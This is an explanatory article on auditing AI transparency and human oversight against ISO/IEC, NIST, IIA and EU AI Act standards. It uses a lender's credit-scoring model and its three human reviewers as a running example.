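# Auditing AI transparency and human oversight against ISO/IEC, NIST and IIA standards

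## What an audit measures against, and what transparency and oversight mean

In an audit of an AI system, the auditor collects evidence about how an organisation builds or uses the system, compares it with written criteria, and reports where the two agree and where they don't. Transparency and human oversight are two properties an auditor can examine this way. Roughly, a system is transparent when the people concerned receive relevant information about it. It is under human oversight when people monitor it and can disregard, change, reverse or stop what it does.

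Three publishers supply most of the written statements that matter here.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, develops International Standards on information technology jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Some of their documents set requirements that an organisation can claim to meet, while others, such as ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), mainly supply terms and categories.

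The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that publishes technical standards and guidance. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and intended for organisations in any sector. NIST is now revising the framework under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body for auditors who examine an organisation from within. It issues mandatory rules for the profession, chiefly the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), and practical guidance such as the *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024).

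ISO/IEC, NIST and the IIA define transparency differently. An auditor who applies one definition without noticing the others can pass a system that a colleague using another would fail on the same evidence.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model from another company. The seller is the system's provider, and the lender, which uses it, is the deployer. The model handles 2,000 loan applications a day. The lender sends the 400 borderline ones to three reviewers, whose job is to check the model's output and intervene where they think it is wrong. Each reviewer works seven hours a day. The lender decides the other 1,600 applications by score, without a reviewer. When it refuses someone, a language model drafts the letter giving the applicant the reasons.

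### Criteria, evidence, finding, conclusion

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026) sets out the basic vocabulary of auditing. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the organisation fulfils the audit criteria.

Audit criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. For ISO, these requirements can include policies, procedures, work instructions, legal duties, contracts and industry standards. The lender's own lending policy can therefore serve as a criterion, just as an international standard can. Within the text of an ISO standard, however, "requirement" means only a provision worded with "shall", which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and not advice worded with "should".

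Suppose the lender's policy is that a reviewer must open every borderline application before the lender refuses it. This policy is the criterion. The auditor draws 60 refusals from one month's borderline cases and checks the access log, which has an entry by a reviewer for 51 of them and none for the other nine. The entries are evidence because they bear on the criterion and a second auditor could verify them. A reviewer's remark that the team always looks at the file becomes evidence only once the auditor has found a way to verify it.

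Comparing the evidence with the criterion produces a finding, in this case a nonconformity. If the criterion came from a statute, the finding would usually be called a "non-compliance". Finally, the auditor considers all the findings together with the audit's objectives and reaches the audit conclusion. Nine unopened files would matter a lot in an audit of human oversight but very little in an audit of how long the lender keeps its records.

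The policy in the example requires only that somebody open each application, which a log entry proves. A reviewer who closed each one after two seconds would therefore conform fully. Collecting evidence more carefully cannot fix a criterion that leaves out what the auditor cares about.

### Who audits, and with what confidence

Auditors classify audits by who examines whom. An internal, or first-party, audit is one that an organisation conducts on itself or has someone conduct on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the examiner has an interest in the organisation, as a customer does. The lender would be conducting a second-party audit if it sent its own staff to examine the company that sold it the scoring model. It might well need to do so, since that company holds much of the information about how the model works. Independent bodies, such as certifiers and regulators, conduct third-party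 audits. ISO wrote its auditing guidelines mainly for first- and second-party audits and refers certifiers to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) adds further rules for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes by which an organisation directs an activity and improves it. A certificate would therefore concern how the lender runs its AI in general, and would be weak evidence that the reviewers properly examined last Tuesday's 400 applications. It also would not in itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. ISO/IEC say this of any "attestation", their word for a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements.

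External assurance comes out of accountancy. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for professional accountants, and IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), usually cited as ISAE 3000, covers subjects other than past financial figures. A practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that will raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject. For the lender, those people might be investors or a consumer body. (Accountants also speak of "attestation", but they mean an engagement in which someone other than the practitioner has measured the subject against the criteria. The lender might publish a statement about its review process, for example, and the practitioner would then check it.)

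An assurance engagement provides either reasonable or limited assurance, depending on how much risk of being wrong the practitioner accepts. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, for example that the lender's statement that reviewers examined every borderline application in March is correct in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. The IAASB still requires limited assurance to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

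The two conclusions can look alike to a hurried reader, though the second may rest on a few interviews and a small sample.

Internal auditors use the same terms more loosely. The IIA's glossary (2024) defines assurance as a statement intended to increase stakeholders' confidence about an organisation's governance, risk management and controls when compared with established criteria. The IIA has been inconsistent about the level of assurance internal audit can provide on AI. *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial*, the Portuguese edition of its AI framework, warns that internal audit will probably be able to provide only limited assurance, because AI is complex and changes quickly. It later describes reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute probability that controls mitigate the risks, and recommends applying the same logic to AI. The IIA's English web page for the framework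 emphasises reasonable assurance.

Part of the trouble is that the IIA, in that passage, uses "reasonable assurance" to describe how well the controls work, while the IAASB uses it to describe how likely the practitioner is to reach the wrong conclusion. An auditor who writes "reasonable assurance" in a report on the lender would do well to say which meaning applies and what work supports it.

### Three definitions of transparency

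The definitions themselves are short.

| Publisher | What transparency is | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Stakeholders receive relevant information about the system, which can cover its features, limitations, data and design choices | Stakeholders of any kind, among them customers, users, regulators and society |
| NIST | The extent to which information about the system and its outputs is available | People who interact with the system, whether or not they know they are doing so |
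| The IIA | The ability to understand easily, in simple terms, the purpose of the AI or algorithm | Not specified |

ISO and IEC, which take their definition of transparency from the AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, require information to reach its recipients. NIST requires only that information be available, which is a lower bar. However, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework chapter that contains the definition, adds that meaningful transparency involves information suited to a person's role and knowledge. The IIA goes further than either by requiring understanding, but only of the system's purpose.

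NIST also distinguishes transparency from explainability and interpretability. Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. At the lender, the "what" might be that the model gave an application a score of 540 and the lender refused it. The "how" is which data went into the model and how the model combined them. The "why" is something like two missed payments in the past year, together with what a score of 540 means for the chance of repayment.

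NIST does not follow this scheme strictly. Its account of transparency goes beyond what happened to one application to include design decisions, training data, and who decided to deploy the system and when.

The IIA uses "explainability" for the ability to explain the mechanics, calculations or results of an algorithm, which covers most of NIST's "how" and at least part of its "why". In ordinary audit usage, too, explainability means that someone can state the factors behind an output in a way people understand. An auditor who follows NIST would therefore place the lender's refusal letters under interpretability, while one who follows the IIA would place them under explainability. The IIA also uses "transparency" inconsistently. It describes the "black box" problem, that nobody can see how a complex model reached its result, as a lack of transparency, but under the IIA's own definition a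 black box with an obvious purpose is transparent.

Now suppose the lender's website has one sentence about its scoring: "We use a computer program to estimate how likely you are to repay a loan," and the provider's manual includes a warning that scores are unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history. The manual is in a shared folder that the reviewers can open, but nobody has told them the manual exists, and applicants have no access to it.

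The scoring model passes under the IIA's definition because anyone can understand what it is for. It clearly fails under the ISO/IEC definition, because the limitation is relevant to a reviewer with a borderline file from a 19-year-old, and neither the reviewer nor the applicant has been told about it. The result under NIST's definition is split. The warning is available to reviewers only in the sense that they could find it. An auditor could argue for a pass on that basis, though a long manual in a folder no one mentioned to them is hardly information suited to their role. The warning is not available to applicants, who interact with the system as soon as they apply.

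If the lender instead deleted the sentence from its website and sent everyone a dense but complete technical description, it would have a better case under ISO/IEC and a worse one under the IIA.

None of the three definitions makes transparency a substitute for quality. As NIST points out, a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, and it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. The problem is more serious with the refusal letters, because one model produces the score and a different model writes the reasons. A letter can reach the applicant and be easy to read, yet give a reason that had nothing to do with the score.

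### Two senses of oversight

"Oversight" is harder to define than transparency, partly because NIST does not list it among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST does note, under reliability, that people may need to intervene when a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. It also includes the ability to shut down or modify a system that does not behave as its operators expect among its approaches to safety.

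In the IIA's framework, "oversight" usually refers to people higher up the organisation. The framework describes executives who answer for AI projects and a board that oversees management. It also recommends an inventory of AI tools that records, among other things, who supervises each one. Many people would take "human in the loop" to mean a person who checks outputs, but the framework uses the phrase in connection with the people who program a simple system to run on its own. An auditor who searched the lender's files for that phrase could therefore collect the wrong evidence.

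Both senses matter to an audit, but each needs its own evidence. A quarterly report on the scoring model to the lender's board is evidence of governance, but it does not show whether a reviewer can overturn a refusal or has ever done so.

The reviewers are the lender's human oversight in the stricter sense. Three people working seven hours each have 21 hours for 400 applications, or three minutes and nine seconds per application if nobody takes a break. An auditor can ask whether that is enough. The answer depends on what a reviewer has to read and decide in that time, and on what the reviewer knows about the model's weaknesses, so a failure of transparency can become a failure of oversight. No reviewer sees the remaining 1,600 applications. They are under human oversight only if someone monitors the model's results as a whole and has the authority to stop it.

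## Choosing the criteria: scope, legal force and fitness for testing

An auditor at the lender has about a dozen published documents to choose from, and few of them deal directly with what three reviewers do with 400 borderline applications. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42005 is a guide to assessing how an AI system might affect people and society, and ISO/IEC 12792 is the transparency taxonomy. ISO and IEC have also issued two technical specifications, which they use when a subject isn't ready for a full standard. TS 6254 covers ways of making models and systems explainable. TS 8200 covers controllability, which is roughly whether a person or another system can take over from an AI system or change what it is doing. A guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is still a draft.

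NIST offers the AI RMF and IR 8312, a 2021 report that proposes four principles for explainable AI. The IIA has its auditing framework.

European standards on AI come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Published European standards have numbers that begin with EN, while drafts begin with prEN.

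| Document | Object | Addressee | Requirements or guidance | Certifiable | Transparency | Human oversight | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Providers and users of AI | Requirements | Yes | Controls on information for users and others | Through controls on responsible use | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | System and its effects | Organisations assessing impact | Guidance | No | One of the matters to assess | Limited | Published 2025 |
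| ISO/IEC 12792 | Information on systems, models and datasets | Stakeholders of any kind | Mainly terms and categories | No | Main subject | Limited | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Models and systems | Stakeholders of any kind | Guidance | No | Explainability | Limited | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | System | Developers and users | Mostly guidance | No | What a controller needs to observe | Main subject, as controllability | Published 2024 |
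| ISO/IEC 42105 | System and its overseers | Organisations using oversight | Guidance | No | Limited | Main subject | Draft |
| NIST AI RMF | Organisation and system | Any organisation | Voluntary guidance | No | A characteristic of trustworthy AI | Part of risk management | Published 2023, under revision |
| NIST IR 8312 | System | Mainly developers | Principles | No | Explainability | Limited | Published 2021 |
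| IIA framework | Governance and the audit function | Internal auditors | Guidance | No | Understanding a system's purpose | Mostly by board and management | Published 2024 |
| EN 18286 | Organisation | Providers of high-risk AI | Both | In principle | Within a quality system | Within a quality system | Harmonised, October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | System | Mainly providers | Both | Not yet | Main subject, with logging | Now in a separate part | Draft |
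| prEN 18229-3 | System | Mainly providers | Both | Not yet | Limited | Main subject | Draft |

The auditor should first check whom a standard is written for. The lender is a deployer, while CEN and CENELEC are writing chiefly for providers. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a short summary of the oversight draft, gives the draft's main audience as organisations "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems. If the auditor reported that the lender had failed to meet this draft, the lender could fairly reply that most of it was meant for somebody else. The auditor could still use it to question the company that sold the model. Under the AI Act, a lender that built its own scoring model would count as a provider because it would be putting the model into service.

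Drafts can also change. In February 2026, a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes on JTC 21's work. By August, oversight had its own draft, which the German standards body DIN opened for public comment until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). An auditor who built a checklist on the February version would now be citing the wrong document. Drafts are useful for ideas, but an auditor who takes a criterion from one should record the version.

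### How a voluntary document gains legal force

Standards published by ISO, CEN or NIST are voluntary by default. A contract can make a standard binding between two companies, and the lender could write one into its own policy. Legislation can also attach a benefit to following a standard, as the EU AI Act does.

The benefit is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard on particular articles of the Act, then checks the standard against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard complies with the corresponding rules. Following the standard has no such legal effect before then, as the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026. In its formal request to CEN and CENELEC, the Commission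 limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard, or the cited part of it, covers.

By late October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, was the only standard that had got that far, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is regularly updated. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

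EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider to have a quality management system. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC includes human oversight among the subjects the standard addresses. But a provider could have sound procedures for designing oversight and still sell an AI system that nobody can properly oversee. Articles 13 and 14 cover the transparency and oversight of the AI system itself, and following EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption of conformity with them.

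An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't fill the gap either. The European Commission decided that the standard could not satisfy Article 17, because ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for. CEN and CENELEC still put the standard out for comment until 12 February 2026 with a view to adopting it as a European standard, though ETUC noted that they did not intend to harmonise it under the Act. A provider could therefore show an auditor a certificate with "EN" in front of the standard's number and wrongly believe it had legal weight. The auditor should check whether the Official Journal lists the standard as harmonised under the Act.

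A language model drafts the lender's refusal letters, which creates a separate difficulty. Such tools usually run on large general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for these models. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission points companies to a code of practice instead. Following the code may be sensible, but it creates no presumption of conformity.

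Whether an auditor can report a breach also depends on the date of the audit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Assessing people's creditworthiness is an Annex III use. If the lender operates in the EU, an auditor who examines it in December 2026 can report how ready it is for these rules but not a breach of them, so "gap" is a better word than "non-compliance". Other laws, such as those on data protection, already bind the lender, and failing to follow them is non-compliance.

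Some US state legislators have also given companies a reason to follow NIST's voluntary guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets a company that discovers a violation through an internal review escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, named both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 and offered a defence to companies that found and fixed their violations. Colorado's legislators later postponed the law, so a lender there should check the current text before relying on any defence in it.

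It is unclear what substantial compliance with the profile means under the Texas rule, because NIST wrote the profile as a set of suggestions from which organisations choose. A company could have good reasons for adopting only a third of them. Until courts or regulators settle the matter, the safest course for the lender is to record which suggestions it adopted, what evidence shows that it carried them out, and why it left out the others. The auditor can then test that record. The law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so a new edition from NIST would change the criteria.

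From 2028, Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. This requirement wouldn't apply to a lender that buys a scoring model from a vendor.

### Five tests of a usable criterion

A document can suit the lender and carry legal weight but still be hard to audit against. Accountants test for this using ISAE 3000, the IAASB's assurance standard, which requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

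A criterion is relevant if the result would help the report's readers make a decision. It is complete if it omits no factor that could change that decision. The lender's policy on opening borderline files is relevant because an unopened file means that nobody reviewed the case, but it is incomplete because a reviewer could comply by opening a file for two seconds.

Reliability means that different auditors who apply the criterion to similar facts reach reasonably consistent results. "Reviewers exercise meaningful oversight" would probably fail this requirement. An auditor can test a criterion by having two colleagues separately mark the same ten files as passing or failing. If they disagree about three or four, the wording needs revising before anyone draws a sample of 60.

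Neutrality is easy to overlook. Suppose the model's vendor proposes that reviewers should agree with the model in at least 95% of borderline cases. Auditors could calculate this rate easily and consistently, but reviewers could meet the target by approving whatever the model recommends. Requiring them to overturn the model in at least 10% of these cases would be no better, because it could push them to reverse sound decisions.

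Finally, the readers have to understand the criterion. A consumer body learns very little from being told that the lender "conforms to its controllability objectives".

These tests often conflict. Auditors tend to be most consistent when they apply criteria based on things they can count, such as log entries, signatures and completed training courses, but counts leave out most of what people want to know about oversight. Adding judgement makes a criterion more complete but less reliable. The auditor usually needs several narrow criteria for one question, with a clear account of what each leaves out.

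The European Commission faces a similar problem when it reviews standards, and uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. The Commission tried the checklist on all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

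One item on the checklist fits human oversight poorly. Under it, requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources. That suits a simple product such as a kettle, but whether the lender's oversight works depends heavily on how much its reviewers know and whether three of them are enough. The Commission evidently doesn't apply the item rigidly, since EN 18286 is about how a company organises itself. Still, an oversight standard that followed it closely could require the scoring model to have a working override button without requiring that anyone have time to use it. An auditor of a deployer would have to find criteria for that elsewhere.

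It would help to know which standards have made AI systems more transparent or easier to control. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written under an agreement with NIST, found no formal or shared method for measuring how far standards development achieves its goals of innovation and trust. Lane also cites NIST's observation that relatively few projects of the main ISO/IEC committee on AI had focused on measurement, and that none dealt with monitoring the effects of deployed systems on society. An auditor who finds that the lender conforms to a standard can therefore report that it conforms, but at present can't conclude from the standard's reputation that applicants are better off as a result.

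### Closed committees and paid access

Under ISAE 3000, unless something suggests otherwise, the auditor may presume that criteria are suitable if law prescribes them, or if a recognised body of experts issued them after a transparent due process and they are relevant to the readers' needs. For standards that the law doesn't yet back, the presumption therefore depends heavily on whether the process counts as transparent.

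Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, argues that the process behind the AI standards isn't transparent. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. JTC 21 doesn't publish its minutes or a list of its participants. The group wanted both made public, along with the experts' employers and any consultants' clients. It also argued that a few large technology companies dominate the work.

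The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had already answered some of this, describing transparency as a key principle for standards organisations and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which every participant must respect. But the same code also limits transparency. As the Commission later explained to the Ombudsman, it commits participants who use information from outside the official minutes not to reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. Even the Commission's own officials can't look up an expert's employer on the committee's online platform, which shows only the national body that appointed each expert.

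The evidence on who sits on the committee is thin. The Commission holds no official statistics and relies on a spring 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. ETUC adds that 146 of 195 eligible people responded and that the results may not be representative. "More than half" of 146 is at least 74 people, or 38% of the whole committee. If most of those who didn't answer work in industry, the majority disappears. It is also doubtful that "independents" should be counted as separate from industry, since they might include the consultants whose clients the complainant wants named.

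None of this proves that big companies control the result. The European Commission points out that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the quality management and risk standards, and that ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds some of this participation, paying an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for their standards work in all fields. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee needs those companies' technical knowledge. That is a reasonable argument for letting the companies take part, but a much weaker one for not naming them.

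The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the decision that closed the case on 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and suggested how. Her inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether JTC 21's own process is transparent enough.

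CEN and CENELEC have shortened the process. In October 2025 their technical boards asked a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains. The working groups still see each draft and can make final comments, and a public enquiry follows. If the draft passes the enquiry, the members skip the usual formal vote, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. A consumer group could therefore point out a mistake in a draft on oversight and still see it published.

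The enquiry can still change a draft, however. According to ETUC, the draft of EN 18286, the first AI Act standard from CEN and CENELEC, drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support, both by number of national members and by population. CEN and CENELEC had to rework it before they could publish it. But writing useful comments takes time and expertise, and not every draft attracts that much attention. The British comment page for the oversight draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, showed four comments.

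The other part of the objection is the price. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the oversight draft, although BSI invites the public to read and comment on it online. Charging for rules is hard to defend once they have legal effect. In March 2024, in a case that Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know brought against the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them.

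The Commission reads the ruling narrowly, accepting a duty to disclose standards whose references are in the Official Journal, but not drafts, minutes or agendas, which it says aren't part of EU law. The Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

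Under the ruling, the lender's auditor should now be able to get EN 18286 by asking the Commission. The ruling doesn't affect ISO/IEC 42001, which the auditor still has to buy. The objection about closed committees doesn't show that the standards are bad, but it is reason enough to put the European drafts through all five tests instead of presuming they are suitable.

### Choosing criteria for the lender

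Suppose the lender's board wants to know whether its reviewers catch wrong refusals and whether applicants and staff get the information they need. The auditor starts with the law in force, the contract with the model's provider and the lender's own policy, because these already bind the lender. The policy supplies one criterion, about opening files. Where these sources don't cover a question, the auditor turns to standards and guidance on that subject and rewrites the advice as statements that evidence could contradict.

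"Reviewers should understand the system's limitations," for example, is good advice but hard to test. The auditor might turn it into "Before handling applications, each reviewer has received the provider's warnings about unreliable scores and can say which applicants the warnings concern." The auditor could check the first half in training records and the second in a short interview. The lender would fail because its reviewers don't know about the provider's manual.

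After a few rounds of this, the list might look as follows.

| Criterion | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer opens every borderline application before the lender refuses it | Lender's policy | A two-second look is enough |
| Each reviewer has received the provider's warnings and can say whom they concern | ISO/IEC definition of transparency | Knowing a warning isn't the same as using it |
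| A reviewer can overturn a refusal without a manager's approval and records the reason | Guidance on controllability and oversight | Reviewers may copy and paste reasons |
| The lender has measured how long a proper review takes and assigns no more files than that allows | Auditor's proposal | Depends on who defines "proper" |
| A named person monitors the 1,600 automatic decisions and has the authority to stop the model | NIST AI RMF | Authority on paper may go unused |

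The fourth criterion covers much of what the policy leaves out. Suppose the auditor and an experienced reviewer work through 30 files together and find that a careful review takes six minutes. The team's 21 hours a day would then be enough for 210 applications, but the lender sends it 400. The auditor should not leave this measurement to the reviewers, who might want a lighter load, or to their manager, who has a budget to meet.

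The auditor records each criterion's source and version, and whether it comes from a law, a policy or an agreement made for this audit. The lender should accept the list before fieldwork starts, since it is much harder to agree on what counts as a failure once the results are known. The lender may well object to the fourth criterion, because meeting it could mean hiring more reviewers. If it does, and the auditor can find no other basis for the criterion, the auditor can still report how little time reviewers have for each application, but can't call that a nonconformity.

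## Planning the audit with guidance written for auditors

With the criteria agreed, the lender's auditor still has to decide whom to interview, which records to request and how many days to spend on each question. ISO/IEC and NIST wrote mainly for people who build or run AI systems, so their documents give little help with these decisions. The IIA writes for auditors, many of whom now need that help. In *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, Loupe (2026) reports that 90% of internal audit functions use AI and 77% include AI assessments in their audit plans.

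The IIA's AI auditing framework has four parts: an overview of AI, a set of first steps, the framework itself, and a checklist with a glossary. All of it is guidance, so an auditor may depart from it. Some other IIA documents are binding on auditors who claim to follow the profession's standards, but none of them is about AI.

### First inquiries and the inventory

The IIA advises auditors to start by reading policies that mention AI, the strategic plan, recent reports to the board and notes from risk assessment meetings. The first question to ask after that is "How is AI being used?" The auditor will probably have to ask several people, because many organisations have no central management of AI and no agreed definition of it.

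If the organisation has a data science team, the auditor asks the team to explain each algorithm it has deployed, including the data it uses, its limitations and its risks. If nobody is sure whether the organisation uses AI, the IIA suggests starting with the IT department, since technology leaders seem the most inclined to experiment. The auditor asks executives whether there is an AI strategy, who is responsible for AI risks, and what part executives play in involving the board.

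The answers go into an inventory, which the auditor either reviews or helps management create. For each use of AI, the inventory should list the department, purpose, tools and risks, and the people who use, manage and supervise it.

The lender's inventory lists at least the scoring model, which the head of lending manages, and the language model that drafts refusal letters. Suppose customer service bought the language model, but customer service and lending each assume the other checks the letters. The space for a supervisor would then be blank. The auditor can raise this before the final report, because the IIA encourages auditors to share such observations promptly.

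The inquiries could also turn up AI that nobody approved. A reviewer with three minutes per application might paste long files into a public chatbot and read the summary. The reviewer would then be relying on one AI system to oversee another, and the lender would be sending applicants' financial details to an outside company.

Next, the auditor finds out what data each system uses, who can change it and where it is stored. If a supplier holds the data, the IIA recommends getting a SOC report, in which an independent assessor evaluates the supplier's controls. It also recommends that the contract include a right to audit. Without that right, the lender's auditor has to rely on the scoring company to provide information voluntarily, so the contract should be one of the first documents the auditor reads.

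### Three domains, three lines

The framework itself has three domains: governance, management and internal audit. They follow the IIA's Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility for risk. The first line is the managers and staff who run an activity and its controls. The second line, which usually includes risk management and compliance, monitors and supports the first. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent assurance and advice. The board, or an equivalent governing body, oversees management and relies on internal audit for much of its information.

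The IIA has since published September guidance that links the Three Lines Model to enterprise risk management (ERM), the process by which an organisation manages all its risks together (Prickett, 2026, *IIA publishes guidance on how the Three Lines Model and ERM can...*).

The lender's three reviewers belong to the first line because they check a machine's output as part of making loans. A compliance officer who rechecked some of their decisions each month would be in the second line. The reviewers decide borderline cases, so the lender would be counting them twice if it also described them as the independent check on those decisions.

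The model helps in planning because it shows who should have noticed a problem before the auditor did. For the nine refusals with no log entry, the auditor can ask whether the head of lending ever looked at the log and whether compliance ever took a sample. If neither did, that lack of checking is a bigger problem than the nine unopened files.

The IIA suggests that internal audit join a cross-functional AI leadership team as an adviser, provided this doesn't compromise its independence. The IIA's earlier texts were blunter. Its 2017 *Artificial Intelligence* warned internal auditors not to own or be responsible for implementing AI processes, policies or procedures, and a sequel added that they must not own the performance metrics.

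The lender's auditor measured a six-minute review time and can use that figure as evidence that three minutes is too short. But if management adopted six minutes as the official staffing standard, next year's audit would measure the lender against the auditor's own number. Management should set the standard itself, and the auditor can then test how management arrived at it.

### Four attributes of an AI project

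The IIA wants organisations to make sure that every AI project is transparent, explainable, responsible and auditable. It has its own definitions of "transparent" and "explainable", and a project needs only an obvious purpose to count as transparent. A responsible project uses AI in an ethical, safe, fair and reliable way. An auditable project leaves logs or similar records from which somebody can trace what happened. The IIA asks for these records because AI may replace or extend processes that auditors will later have to test.

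An auditor should check auditability in the first week, before drawing a sample, because poor records can make the rest of the plan impossible. If the lender keeps each score but overwrites the application data behind it, nobody can reconstruct why the model gave an applicant a score of 540. If the access log records when a reviewer opened a file but not when the reviewer closed it, the auditor can test the lender's policy but can't find reviews that lasted only two seconds.

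None of the four attributes concerns a person's power to intervene, and neither do any of the sixteen desirable attributes of AI in the framework's longer list, which range from "accurate" to "law-abiding". An auditor could reasonably argue that responsible use of a credit model requires effective human review, but would need another source for the details of what effective review involves.

### The black box and the limits of assurance

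The IIA gives auditors and risk managers three steps for dealing with a system whose workings they can't see:

1. Record and communicate what information is missing. In the IIA's example, a supplier gives no details of the data it used to train an algorithm.
2. Keep assessing the possible effects and update the board. In the example, several biased results suggest that something is wrong with the training data.
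3. Advise on how to reduce the risk. The organisation in the example moves to a supplier with better documentation.

Suppose the scoring company warns about applicants with short credit histories but doesn't say how unreliable their scores are. The auditor records the gap, and the board then hears that some of the 1,600 automatic decisions each day concern these applicants. The lender could press the supplier for error rates, find another supplier, or send these applications to the reviewers.

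The last option would leave reviewers less time for each file, although it sounds the most cautious. If there are 100 such applications a day, the reviewers' daily load would rise from 400 files to 500, and their time per file would fall from three minutes and nine seconds to about two and a half minutes. Unless the lender also hired another reviewer, it would be making up for missing information by weakening its human oversight.

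The IIA's example has another limitation. A supplier that withholds documents can solve the problem by handing them over, but the IIA also applies the term "black box" to deep learning models whose processing is too complex to follow, and documents about the training data won't change that. The lender's contract manager can chase missing documents, but the plan needs to allow for a specialist to check whether the reasons in refusal letters match what the model did. The IIA accepts that internal auditors may need outside technical help and doesn't expect them to master the subject.

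The IIA bases its warning about limited assurance on complexity and the pace of change, and it also mentions a shortage of tools, widely adopted methods and training. These difficulties affect some questions more than others. An auditor can be quite confident about whether a reviewer opened a file, even when a computer produced the score in it, but finding out why the model produced that score is much harder. It makes sense to set the expected level of assurance question by question, because a single low level for the whole audit would understate how much assurance the auditor can give on the easier questions.

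### What the checklist leaves out

The checklist at the end of the framework has about 70 items, each with a space for its status or results. They cover strategy, policies, staffing, training, data, project management, risk assessment and reports to the board. The IIA calls the checklist a quick-start guide and expects auditors to adapt it.

It contains very little about human review of outputs. No item is about whether a person checks individual results, whether that person can overturn one, or how often anyone has done so. A few items come close:

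- Staffing levels should be sufficient to support AI initiatives and controls. An auditor could apply this to the three reviewers, but the item includes no way to judge what is sufficient.
- The organisation should define operational responsibilities for the staff on AI projects. A job description would satisfy this.
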